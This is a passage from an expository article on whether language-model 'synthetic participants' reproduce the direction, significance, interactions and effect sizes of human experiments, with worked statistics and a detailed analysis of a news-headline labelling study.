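# Do Synthetic Participants Reproduce the Conclusions of Human Experiments? Direction, Significance, Interactions and Effect Size

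## What synthetic participants are and what an experiment concludes

A synthetic participant is a language model given a description of a person and prompted to answer a study's questions as that person would. Social scientists began using synthetic participants around 2022, first to imitate survey respondents and soon after to rerun experiments, because a simulated study takes minutes and costs much less than recruiting people. The practice has spread quickly. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht, who is sceptical of the practice, reports that it has already produced several startups and hundreds of research papers.

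Researchers run experiments to reach conclusions, for instance that a message changes people's minds, or that it persuades young people but not older ones. Synthetic participants can replace human ones without harm if an analysis of their answers leads to the same conclusions. A single experiment supports several conclusions, and synthetic participants can reproduce some but not others.

### From language model to participant

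A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. To produce text, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model assigns a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas" after "Can you come". Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two.

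A persona prompt describes the person the model should imitate, for example by age, sex and party. Because the model's output depends on the preceding text, this description shifts the probabilities of the answers that follow. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, set out the usual layout: a description of a person or group (such as American women over 40), then a stimulus such as a short scenario, then the questions. Some descriptions are a single line, but others are elaborate. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock interview assembled from a real respondent's survey answers on demographics, ideology and personality, followed by a short narrative portrait.

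To simulate an experiment, a researcher writes persona prompts, assigns each one at random to the treatment or control text, and records one answer per call to the model. The result is a table with one row per participant, which statistical software processes exactly as it would human data.

That analysis assumes that each call is like picking a random person who fits the description. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this by asking each GPT-4o persona each opinion question fifty times. For 57% of persona-question pairs, the answer never changed. People of the same age, sex and party disagree far more than that, so a synthetic sample can contain much less variety than its number of rows suggests.

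### Origins

Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling" in a 2023 paper in *Political Analysis*. For each of thousands of respondents to American election surveys, they wrote a first-person backstory and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, complete a sentence about that person's vote. The model's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, against 0.404 among the human respondents. For Donald Trump in 2020, an election held after the model's training text ended, the model's average was 0.472, against 0.412 among the respondents. Argyle and colleagues claimed that the simulated responses were faithful to groups, and did not expect each silicon subject to match the person it was based on. Their studies had no treatment, so the results concern levels of opinion and don't show whether the model reproduces treatment effects.

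Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, then proposed "Turing Experiments", in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants in an experiment. Each persona consisted only of a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Huang". In the Ultimatum Game, the simulated participant accepts or rejects another player's division of $10, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The largest model they tried on this game followed the human pattern, accepting almost all offers of half or more and few offers of a tenth or less. The smallest models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 synthetic participants obeyed until the last electric shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 human subjects (65%). With only 40 people in the original study, chance alone could produce that ten-point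 gap. The clearest failure came from general-knowledge questions. Most of the participants simulated with the newer models gave exactly correct values for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, an effect Aher and colleagues called "hyper-accuracy distortion".

In economics, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, coined the term *Homo silicus* for a language model used as a simulated economic agent, after *Homo economicus*, the idealised rational agent of economic theory. The researcher gives the agent preferences and information and observes what it does. One of their simulations extends a 1986 survey in which about 82% of human subjects judged it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. In the current version of the paper, revised in 2026, GPT-4 receives personas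 from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian" and new prices from $16 to $100. Left-leaning personas judged the store more harshly, and judgments were generally harsher for larger price rises. Both patterns are plausible, but they can't be checked against the original survey, which varied neither politics nor price. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical.

### Simulating answers and forecasting results

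A researcher can also ask the model to predict a study's results instead of simulating participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, described to GPT-4 an experiment on reactions to professionals who express anger at work and asked it to predict 24 effect sizes. Averaged over 50 runs, the model's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the observed effects, about as well as the averaged forecasts of 119 researchers (0.87). Most of the correlation came from distinguishing between the six traits that people rated, such as warmth and dominance, because the differences by gender were small.

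Others have used the same direct method on larger collections. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models without internet access forecast effects from study registrations and pre-analysis plans. It found the forecasts generally very accurate, but cautioned that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast.

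A simulation returns individual answers, so the researcher can calculate their average and spread and split them by sex or party, while a forecast returns only the numbers requested. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the same model would make good participants, because a model may predict an experiment's result and still produce individual answers that do not reproduce it.

Jang and colleagues found such a gap in survey questions. They used GPT-4o to estimate how Americans answer 100 opinion questions in two ways. When they added up the answers of 100 personas, the distribution differed from the human one by 0.46 on average, meaning that nearly half of the answers would have to move to another option for the two to match. When they asked for the percentages directly in one call, the error was 0.22. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that asking directly was more accurate,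 using other models and two other large surveys.

### What a two-group experiment concludes

The anger study that Lippert and colleagues used has a simple design that illustrates the basic terms. Each participant sees a professional respond to an incident at work, either with anger (the treatment) or without it (the control), and then rates that professional's competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people see each version and rate competence from 1 to 7. The average rating is 4.6 in the control group and 4.1 in the anger group, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.5 in both.

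The **treatment effect** is the difference in average outcome between the groups, here 4.1 − 4.6 = −0.5. Another 200 people would have given a somewhat different figure, and the **standard error** measures how much the estimate would vary over such repetitions:

√(1.5²/100 + 1.5²/100) ≈ 0.21

A **95% confidence interval** extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −0.92 to −0.08. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. The **p-value** is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if anger had no effect. Here it is about 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the effect is statistically significant.

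A difference of half a point on a seven-point scale is hard to compare with, say, a change in dollars donated. **Cohen's d** removes the unit by dividing the difference by the standard deviation. Here that gives −0.5/1.5 ≈ −0.33, or about a third of a standard deviation.

Suppose half the participants in each group see a man and half see a woman. If anger lowers the man's rating by 0.3 points and the woman's by 0.7, the **main effect** of anger is the average of the two effects, still −0.5, and the **interaction** is the effect for the woman minus the effect for the man, −0.4. Interactions are harder to establish because they compare two differences, each from half the sample. The standard error here is 0.42, double that of the main effect, and the p-value is about 0.35. Earlier research had suggested that anger raises men's standing and damages women's. The 119 researchers expected biases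 of this kind in the real study, but such biases did not reliably appear among its 7,665 participants.

This small experiment provides evidence on at least four claims: anger has an effect on perceived competence, the effect is negative, it amounts to half a point, and it is larger for women. The data support the last claim only weakly. The table compares the human result with four invented synthetic samples of the same size.

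| Sample | Treatment effect | Standard deviation | Cohen's d | 95% confidence interval | Effect for man / woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.33 | −0.92 to −0.08 | −0.3 / −0.7 |
| Synthetic, answers too alike | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.64 to −0.36 | −0.3 / −0.7 |
| Synthetic, effect too large | −1.2 | 1.5 | −0.80 | −1.62 to −0.78 | −1.0 / −1.4 |
| Synthetic, effect too small | −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.13 | −0.62 to 0.22 | 0.0 / −0.4 |
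| Synthetic, groups reversed | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.33 | −0.92 to −0.08 | −0.7 / −0.3 |

Anger lowers the rating in all five samples. When the answers are too alike, the effect in points is exactly right, but Cohen's d is three times too large, and the interaction, which is far from significant among the humans, becomes significant (p ≈ 0.005). When the effect is too large, the first two claims still hold but the third is wrong. When the effect is too small, the interval includes zero, and a researcher would report no significant effect. The sample with the groups reversed reproduces every overall figure but shows the larger penalty in the wrong group.

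Significance needs special care with synthetic data, because the researcher chooses the sample size at almost no cost. With 10,000 synthetic participants per group in place of 100, an effect of 0.05 points would reach the same p-value as the half-point effect above. Zhu and colleagues' notation shows what the extra calls cannot buy. They distinguish the human effect from the model's:

τ_H = E[Y(1, H) − Y(0, H)]

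τ_L = E[Y(1, L) − Y(0, L)]

Y is the outcome with treatment (1) or without it (0), in humans (H) or in the language model (L), and E is the average over the people or personas. More calls to the model make the estimate of τ_L more precise but give no information about the distance between τ_L and τ_H. No standard error computed from synthetic answers includes that distance.

Real comparisons also show that synthetic participants can reproduce some of an experiment's conclusions and miss others. Zhu and colleagues reran three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o. In the first two, people accepted riskier policies when the text counted lives lost instead of lives saved, and they were more inclined to see hostile intent behind a military incident when it caused deaths. The synthetic participants reproduced both significant effects. The third experiment tested whether a proposal loses support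 when it comes from an adversary. Neither humans nor GPT-4o with personas showed a significant effect, but GPT-4o without personas did, so a researcher relying on it would have reported a finding that is absent from the human data. Even with personas, the effect sizes did not match the human ones. The team also tested 108 interactions between a treatment and a personal characteristic. The human and synthetic results agreed on significance for 91 of them, and in all 91 the interaction was not significant. Of the other 17, six were significant only among humans and eleven only in the model.

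GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models also tend to get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested several frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as baselines for a specialised model named Chiron. The baselines predicted the correct direction for 78.6% to 83.3% of effects, but their average error in Cohen's d ranged from 0.798 to 3.895. Even the smallest average error is more than twice the size of the effect in the anger example.

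### Substitute, pilot, supplement

How much such errors matter depends on what the synthetic participants are used for. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish three strategies. In the most ambitious, researchers show that a model matches human results in one setting, then use it alone, in place of human participants, in a related setting. Every conclusion they then publish, including any about effect size or subgroups, depends on the model, and whether that is ever defensible is disputed. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), a study of two vaccination trials, concludes that in trials of real interventions synthetic participants do not supply the size of the treatment's effect, which is what such trials are meant to measure.

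A pilot requires less of synthetic participants, because the researcher uses the simulation only to catch confusing questions or choose among many possible treatments, and then runs the chosen design on people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool for this purpose that turns a study plan into 50 personas, one of them a 63-year-old tatami craftsman who left school at fifteen, and records each one's reasoning along with the answers. Getting the direction of an effect right may be enough to pick a promising treatment. Horton and colleagues also suggest using pilots for power calculations, which determine how many people a study needs and depend on the size of the effect. A researcher who expects a d of 1.0 when the true value is 0.33 will recruit about a ninth of the participants required.

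Model predictions can supplement human answers in the same analysis. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) treats them as auxiliary measurements in a randomised experiment on people. The human answers correct the model's bias, and the predictions can reduce the standard error. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the predictions track the human participants' answers.

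## Running an experiment on a model: a news-headline study analysed both ways

A direct way to find out which conclusions of a completed human experiment a model reproduces is to have the model answer in place of each participant and run the same statistical analysis on both sets of answers. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, April 2026) did this with an experiment on whether a credibility label changes how accurate a news headline seems. Because the analysis is the same, any difference in the results must come from the answers.

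### The experiment and its synthetic copy

In the human experiment, 522 Americans rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. A control group of 278 saw the headlines alone, and the other 244 saw each headline with an AI-generated label ("Inaccurate", "Unverified", "Somewhat Accurate" or "Accurate"). Both groups appear to come from a larger experiment reported in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), in which 1,000 people each rated 21 headlines and ChatGPT supplied the labels. At 21 headlines each, the 522 people would have given almost 11,000 ratings.

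Hoq and Weninger wrote one prompt for each rating. The prompt gave the participant's political affiliation and, where available, age bracket, gender and education, then the exact text of the headline and, for the treatment group, the label the participant had seen. The model had to reply with a single whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt left out whether the headline leaned left or right, which the researchers used only in the analysis. They ran the prompts on GPT-5.2, a large OpenAI model from late 2025, and on two much smaller models from 2024, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Both smaller models fit on a researcher's own computer.

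Using one prompt per human rating makes the synthetic sample the same size as the human one, so a result cannot become significant merely because extra calls to the model enlarged the sample. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule for whole studies.

The model's version of the study differs from the human experiment in two ways. A person rates the headlines one after another and may compare them, while each prompt contains no record of earlier ratings. People also saw randomly generated counts of likes, shares and comments, which the prompt template omits. This omission probably matters little, since these counts had no significant effect on perceived accuracy in the larger experiment.

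### Ratings of friendly and hostile headlines

The first test concerns political bias. Hoq and Weninger classified each rating as ingroup if the headline's leaning matched the participant's politics, outgroup if it opposed them, and neutral otherwise. An ordinary regression would treat the 11,000 ratings as independent, but they are not, because some people are more trusting than others on all 21 headlines and some headlines seem more plausible to nearly everyone.

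A **mixed-effects model** allows for both. In its simplest form, the rating that person i gives headline j is

y_ij = β₀ + β_I·I_ij + β_O·O_ij + u_i + v_j + e_ij

I_ij is 1 for an ingroup headline and O_ij is 1 for an outgroup headline; both are 0 for a neutral one. The coefficients β_I and β_O measure how many points higher or lower ingroup and outgroup headlines score than neutral ones. These are the "fixed" effects, the same for everyone. The "random" effects u_i and v_j are the general leniency of person i and the general plausibility of headline j, and e_ij is whatever remains. The model estimates how widely leniency and plausibility vary, and accounts for that variation when calculating the uncertainty of the β's.

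Among the human participants, β_I was −0.701 and β_O was −1.200. People trusted neutral headlines most and rated headlines from their own side 0.499 points above headlines from the other side. GPT-5.2 produced a gap of 0.431, 86% of the human gap. Gemma produced the same order as the human participants but a gap of 0.181 (36%), and Llama produced no gap.

GPT-5.2 looks somewhat less accurate when the two coefficients are read separately. It rated ingroup headlines 0.969 points below neutral ones and outgroup headlines 1.400 points below, overestimating the penalties by 0.27 and 0.20 points. These errors mostly cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. But a researcher using GPT-5.2 to estimate how much credibility a headline loses by favouring the reader's own side would have overestimated the loss by 38%.

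### The average effect of the label

Only the label was under the experimenters' control. Nobody can randomly assign a person's politics, so the gap above is a pattern in the ratings, whereas the difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups is a treatment effect. For this second test Hoq and Weninger used a two-way **analysis of variance** (ANOVA), which divides the variation in the ratings into a part that goes with the label, a part that goes with political affiliation (liberal, moderate or conservative), a part that goes with the interaction of the two, and a remainder called error. They measured each effect by **partial eta squared**:

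η_p² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

SS stands for sum of squares, which measures the amount of variation in each part. A value of .003 for the label means that the label accounts for 0.3% of the variation left after setting aside the other two parts.

| | Humans | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingroup–outgroup gap, in points | 0.499 | 0.431 | 0.181 | about 0 |
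| Label effect, η_p² | .003 | .002 | .001 | .168 |
| Label × affiliation interaction, η_p² | .002 | negligible | .008 | .011 |
| Correlation with human headline-level shifts | – | .861 | .851 | .716 |

The label slightly raised perceived accuracy among human participants. Hoq and Weninger report that all three models reproduced the direction of this effect. GPT-5.2's effect was close in size to the human one, Gemma's was smaller, and Llama's was far larger.

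In Gemma's answers, the interaction between label and politics (.008) is much larger than the label effect itself (.001), so a researcher would conclude that the label matters mainly through the reader's politics. In the human data, the interaction is slightly smaller than the label effect. GPT-5.2 errs the other way and shows practically no interaction. Hoq and Weninger count this as close agreement, which is fair in terms of size, but GPT-5.2 does not reproduce the small difference between political groups in the human data.

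Partial eta squared (η_p²) has a quadratic scale, so comparing its values directly exaggerates differences in how far ratings moved. For two groups of about equal size, η_p² is approximately d²/(d² + 4), where d is Cohen's d. The human value corresponds to a d of about 0.11, GPT-5.2's to 0.09, Gemma's to 0.06 and Llama's to 0.90. Llama's η_p² is 56 times the human value, but its d is about eight times as large, which is still a gross error. Gemma's d is a little over half the human one.

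η_p² also has no sign, because it is calculated from squared differences. A label that lowered every rating by 0.3 points would have the same η_p² as one that raised every rating by 0.3. Checking whether two effects have the same direction therefore requires the group averages. The interaction has no single direction, because three political groups can differ from one another in many ways. A label that works best on liberals could have the same interaction η_p² as one that works best on conservatives.

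Finally, like Cohen's d, the measure depends on how much the answers vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label adds 0.3 points to people's ratings, which have a standard deviation of 2.7. This gives a d of 0.11 and an η_p² of .003. If a model's ratings also rise by 0.3 points but have a standard deviation of 0.9, d is 0.33 and η_p² is .027, nine times the human value for the same shift. The .168 alone therefore does not show how much of Llama's excess comes from a larger shift and how much from answers that are too alike. Hoq and Weninger acknowledge that their effect sizes depend on how responses are scaled. Reporting the label effect in points, as they did for the political gap, would have avoided the problem.

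Statistical significance is also a weak test here. With 11,000 ratings treated as independent, an η_p² of .001 gives a p-value of about .001. The 2025 paper's ANOVAs treat ratings this way, with about 21,000 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information) for 1,000 people. But the experimenters assigned the label to people, so one person's 21 ratings are not 21 separate trials of the label. Ignoring this makes even tiny effects look well established in both the human and synthetic data.

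### Shifts headline by headline

An average over all headlines can also hide most of the labels' effect, because "Accurate" should raise a rating and "Inaccurate" should lower it. If labels raised the ratings of twelve headlines by one point and lowered those of nine by one point, the average effect would be only 0.14 points. In the 2025 experiment, the type of label was strongly related to the ratings (F(3, 5062) = 831.62, η_p² of about .33, a hundred times the η_p² for comparing label with no label). Part of that relation must come from the headlines themselves, since ChatGPT presumably called a headline inaccurate when it was implausible.

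Hoq and Weninger's third test deals with this by comparing each headline with itself. For every headline and political group they subtracted the average rating without the label from the average rating with it:

Δ = average rating with label − average rating without label

This yields 63 shifts, which matches 21 headlines times three political groups. They then correlated the shifts in each model's ratings with the human shifts. The correlation was .861 for GPT-5.2, .851 for Gemma and .716 for Llama.

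GPT-5.2 and Gemma are practically tied on this correlation. With 63 points, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's correlation is roughly .78 to .91 from sampling error alone, and the true interval is wider because each headline appears three times. Yet Hoq and Weninger describe GPT-5.2's shifts as close to human scale and Gemma's as compressed. The correlation does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on scale. If a label moves three headlines by −2, 0 and +2 points among people and by −1, 0 and +1 in a model, the correlation is 1 even though the model's shifts are half as large.

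Which model is good enough therefore depends on the use. The small, free Gemma could have predicted which headlines a label would affect most about as well as GPT-5.2, but it would have underestimated how many points a label takes off a false headline.

Llama's result is harder to interpret. Hoq and Weninger call its shifts inflated, but elsewhere describe the line through them as too flat and displaced. Both can be true if the mere presence of a label moved most of Llama's ratings a long way in the same direction, and the shifts varied too little between headlines. That would also explain how Llama can have by far the largest average effect and the weakest match to the human pattern.

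### How far the result extends

This single experiment can't show why GPT-5.2 did best, because the three models differ in many ways. Size is the most obvious explanation, but GPT-5.2 may also have known more about the news. The 2025 paper's sample headline is about Jill Biden's support for Hunter Biden's December 2024 pardon. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 came out before the pardon and GPT-5.2 came out a year after it, so only GPT-5.2 could have learned during training whether such a headline was true.

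The researchers also set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token, and at 0 it takes the most probable one. This makes the run repeatable, but the model then produces the same rating for any two participants with the same description who saw the same headline and label. The reduced variation shrinks the error term and can inflate partial eta squared. A higher temperature might not have helped much. Jang and colleagues' GPT-4o personas often gave the same answer all fifty times. Liu and colleagues varied the temperature of a newer Gemma model from 0.1 to 1.0 across twelve rebuilt studies and found no consistent effect on its agreement with human conclusions.

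Other choices may matter more, but Hoq and Weninger tried only one prompt format and one way of describing participants. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* compares 252 ways of configuring a synthetic sample for two psychological questionnaires, and finds that the configurations varied substantially in how well they matched human rankings, distributions and correlations. A different but equally reasonable prompt might have moved the results from Gemma or GPT-5.2 closer to the human figures or further away.

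A quite different procedure produced broadly the same pattern. *LLMs in the Lab*, a 2026 preprint, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity only the pre-registration of a randomised trial, which is the plan filed before data collection, and had each system generate a complete data set of individual participants. One trial used a mathematical reasoning task and another a social judgment task. All three systems got the direction of the effects right and reproduced the original pattern of significance. Gemini consistently overestimated the effect sizes, while Perplexity came closest to the human data.

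The success on direction is weaker evidence because a pre-registration normally states the expected result, and a system that wrote data to fit that hypothesis would get the direction right whenever the hypothesis was correct. Hoq and Weninger's prompts contained no hypothesis and never showed the model both conditions side by side, so the agreement on direction in their study is stronger evidence.

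### Turning published studies into programs

Hoq and Weninger had their own materials and every individual answer. A researcher repeating the exercise on someone else's experiment must first reconstruct what participants saw and in which order, often from a methods section and a few appendices. Recent tools partly automate this. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026)* presents one that turns a published study into a computer program built around two operations. "Show" gives participants information, and "Ask" puts a question to them and collects the answers. Ordinary code does the rest, such as assigning conditions, repeating rounds or calculating payoffs.

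The headline experiment would be a short program that assigns each participant to a group, then runs Show and Ask 21 times, each time showing a headline with or without its label and asking for a rating. The tool gives participants a memory by default, so each rating could depend on the previous ones, as it can in people. Switching the memory off would give Hoq and Weninger's version.

A language model drafts the program from the paper and its supplements, and a researcher checks the draft against the source. When twelve social scientists tried this on studies they knew well, the tool flagged 98 details as missing, unclear or contradictory, between 4 and 15 per study. In a reconstruction of a 1995 experiment on anchoring, people estimate a quantity after seeing a high or a low number. The tool could not read some of those numbers from a scanned table, so the researcher had to enter them by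 hand. If the tool had made up plausible numbers instead, the program would still have run, but it would have tested a different experiment. *UnexpectedParrots*, the piloting tool described earlier, similarly stops with an error if the plan for a draft study mentions a stimulus but does not include it.

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran twelve classic studies on ten models, most of them small or inexpensive. The models matched the human results less closely than in the headline study. Where people had shown an effect in one direction, half of the synthetic results showed no effect or the opposite one. Where the direction matched, 54% of the synthetic effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. The models often failed to show a framing effect like the one that GPT-4o had reproduced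 for Zhu and colleagues, because they chose the safe option whether the wording stressed gains or losses. In another study, students had rated other students' comfort with campus drinking 1.71 points higher than their own, but the median gap in the simulations was 0.63 points.

Some of this disagreement may come from the reconstruction. The original papers contain summary statistics but no individual records, so nobody can write a persona for each real participant as Hoq and Weninger did. The studies also had to be converted to text. The tool for executable programs cannot yet handle experiments that depend on physical action, bodily measurements or immersive media, and even studies that are easy to convert can lose something. One of the twelve, a bargaining experiment, compares offers made for real and hypothetical money. A language model receives no money in either case, so the two conditions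 differ only in wording.

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, treat every such decision as a translation that researchers should record and justify. They warn against "translation hacking", which means adjusting these decisions until the desired result appears. Their example is an experiment in which groups of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew their own place in the distribution. The AI version replaced free discussion with a fixed speaking order and cash with symbolic payoffs. Most groups in both versions chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, but the majority was larger among AI groups (29 of 33) than among human groups (23 of 34).

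The result also depended on choices with no counterpart in the original experiment, including the models' country of origin and the personas' language. With American models, 21 of 33 groups chose that principle. With Chinese models, 15 of 33 did, while 14 preferred to maximise the income of the worst-off. When the agents worked in English, 30 of 34 groups agreed on the usual principle. In Spanish, only 17 of 34 did, and 15 reached no agreement.

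## Statistics that compare conclusions and statistics that compare sizes

After a set of experiments is rerun with synthetic participants, each effect i has a human estimate h_i and a synthetic estimate s_i, both with a standard error. Many statistics can summarise how well these pairs agree, and different statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

Suppose five treatments change people's answers by 2, 4, −1, 6 and 0 points on a 100-point scale, and the synthetic effects are exactly double: 4, 8, −2, 12 and 0. A researcher using the synthetic results would correctly identify the best treatment, but would overestimate its benefit by a factor of two when judging whether it is worth its cost.

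The comparison has to use effects, because accurate answers do not guarantee accurate effects. Hullman warns in the blog post *Validating language models as study participants* that even a very small bias in the answers can distort an estimate if the errors are related to the variables under study. If a model's answers are one point too high in the treatment group and one point too low in the control group, its average error is zero, but its treatment effect is two points too large.

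### Direction and significance

**Sign agreement** is the share of effects that point the same way:

sign agreement = (number of effects where s_i and h_i have the same sign) / (number of effects compared)

Four of the five human effects in the example have a direction, and the synthetic effects match the direction of all four, so sign agreement is 100%. It would still be 100% if the synthetic effects were a hundred times too large.

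A percentage can also be high because researchers often record effects in the expected direction as positive. If 80% of the human effects are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 80%, and a model has to beat that baseline. Effects near zero add noise to the percentage. When the true effect is half a standard error above zero, the human estimate is negative 31% of the time, and a model with the right sign is then counted as wrong.

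**Significance agreement** is the share of effects for which the human and synthetic results are either both significant or both non-significant. Calculating it requires a two-by-two table that includes the human nulls, the effects that were not significant among people. Without them, a model that produced a significant result for every effect would score 100%. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues review, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the human nulls.

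Even the full table can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Zhu and colleagues' 108 tests of interactions, with GPT-4o as the participants, give this table:

| | Significant in GPT-4o | Not significant in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Significant among people | 0 | 6 |
| Not significant among people | 11 | 91 |

The verdicts agree in 91 of 108 cases, or 84%. But 94% of the human results and 90% of the synthetic ones were not significant, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with those frequencies would agree 85% of the time. **Cohen's kappa** subtracts this chance agreement:

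κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.843 − 0.854) / (1 − 0.854) ≈ −0.08

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o's results therefore did not help predict which interactions would be significant among people. However, the human data may have contained few real interactions to reproduce. With a threshold of 0.05, about five of 108 tests would be significant even if none of the interactions existed.

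The two-by-two table also counts a significant increase and a significant decrease as agreement, unless the researcher splits the significant results by sign. And it treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposites. Liu and colleagues avoid both problems with a Probability Alignment Score (PAS). For each test, they convert the human evidence into three probabilities, that the effect is positive, negative or absent, and do the same for the synthetic evidence. The score is the probability that the two agree:

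PAS = P_h(+)·P_s(+) + P_h(−)·P_s(−) + P_h(0)·P_s(0)

The probabilities come from Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a Bayes factor of 9 gives an effect a probability of 0.9. If the human evidence gives probabilities of 0.9 for a positive effect and 0.1 for none, and the synthetic evidence gives 0.6 and 0.4, the PAS is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

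A low PAS can result from weak human evidence as well as from a poor model. If the human data make an effect and its absence equally likely, even a synthetic sample with identical evidence scores only 0.5. Individual test scores across Liu and colleagues' twelve classic studies were often extreme, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. An average of about 0.5 therefore reflects a mixture of clear successes and clear failures more than it reflects a typical test.

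### Order

The **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

r = Σ(h_i − h̄)(s_i − s̄) / √[Σ(h_i − h̄)² · Σ(s_i − s̄)²]

Here h̄ and s̄ are the average human and synthetic effects. Doubling every effect or adding a constant to each leaves r at 1. If the synthetic effects were 5, 7, 2, 9 and 3, three points above the human ones, r would still be 1, even though the one harmful treatment would appear helpful. Hoq and Weninger planned to assess the pattern of their 63 headline shifts with a correlation and the size with a separate error measure.

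**Rank correlation**, usually Spearman's, applies the same formula to the effects' ranks. It suits a researcher who only needs to choose among treatments, and one huge effect cannot dominate it. But it discards even more information about size than Pearson's correlation does. If the synthetic effects were the cubes of the human ones (8, 64, −1, 216 and 0), the rank correlation would be 1 and the Pearson correlation 0.88.

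Both correlations depend on which condition the researcher calls the treatment. Suppose three human effects are 2, 3 and 4 and the corresponding synthetic effects are 4, 3 and 2, so that r is −1. If the researcher only swaps the labels "treatment" and "control" in the second experiment, both of its effects become −3 and r rises to 0.85. Sign agreement and the size of each error stay the same after such a swap, so they are safer when the labels are arbitrary.

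Sampling error usually lowers a correlation, because chance moves the human and synthetic estimates independently. A standard correction divides by the reliability of each set of estimates, which is the share of its variance that does not come from sampling error:

corrected r = r / √(R_h · R_s), where R = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimates)

With a human reliability of 0.7 and a synthetic reliability of 0.95, the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.65 to 0.80. In a small collection, the reliabilities are uncertain and the corrected figure can exceed 1. The correction also assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the model learned the published results in training, its estimates may share the human sampling error, which would make the corrected correlation too high. The correction does not restore information about scale, so the corrected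 correlation can be 1 even when the synthetic effects are twice the size of the human ones.

### Size

The simplest measure of size is the **ratio of effects**, s_i / h_i, which is 2 for four of the treatments in the example and undefined for the fifth. Ratios are unstable when the human effect is near zero. Liu and colleagues excluded such effects before counting how many synthetic effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. Ordinary averages of ratios are also misleading. If a model halves one effect and doubles another, the average ratio is 1.25, which suggests exaggeration. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives 1, even though both effects are the wrong size.

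**Mean bias** is the average of the differences s_i − h_i, which is 2.2 points in the example. Positive and negative errors cancel, so a model that doubles every effect would have a mean bias of zero if the human effects average zero.

The **calibration slope** comes from a regression of the human effects on the synthetic ones, h = a + b·s:

b = Σ(h_i − h̄)(s_i − s̄) / Σ(s_i − s̄)² = r · SD(h) / SD(s)

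SD is the standard deviation of the effects. In the example, b = 1 × 2.56/5.12 = 0.5, so each additional synthetic point corresponds to half a human point. Multiplying the synthetic effects by 0.5 would correct them exactly, because the intercept a is zero. If a were not zero, every synthetic effect would be wrong by the same amount even with a slope of 1.

A slope below 1 can mean that the synthetic effects are too large, but b also falls when the correlation falls. If a model produces effects of the right sizes but assigns them to the wrong treatments, the slope is below 1 even though the effects are not exaggerated overall. Comparing SD(h) with SD(s) shows which problem is present.

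**RMSE**, the root-mean-square error, measures the typical gap between the two estimates:

RMSE = √[(1/n) · Σ(s_i − h_i)²]

For the doubled effects, the gaps are 2, 4, −1, 6 and 0. Their squares add up to 57, so the RMSE is √(57/5) = 3.38 points. These gaps equal the human effects, so a forecast of zero for all five treatments would have the same RMSE. A model that multiplies every effect by k has |k − 1| times the RMSE of the zero forecast, so any model that more than doubles every effect has a higher RMSE than the zero forecast.

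An RMSE therefore needs the zero forecast beside it as a baseline. It also includes sampling error. On average, the squared gap for one effect is

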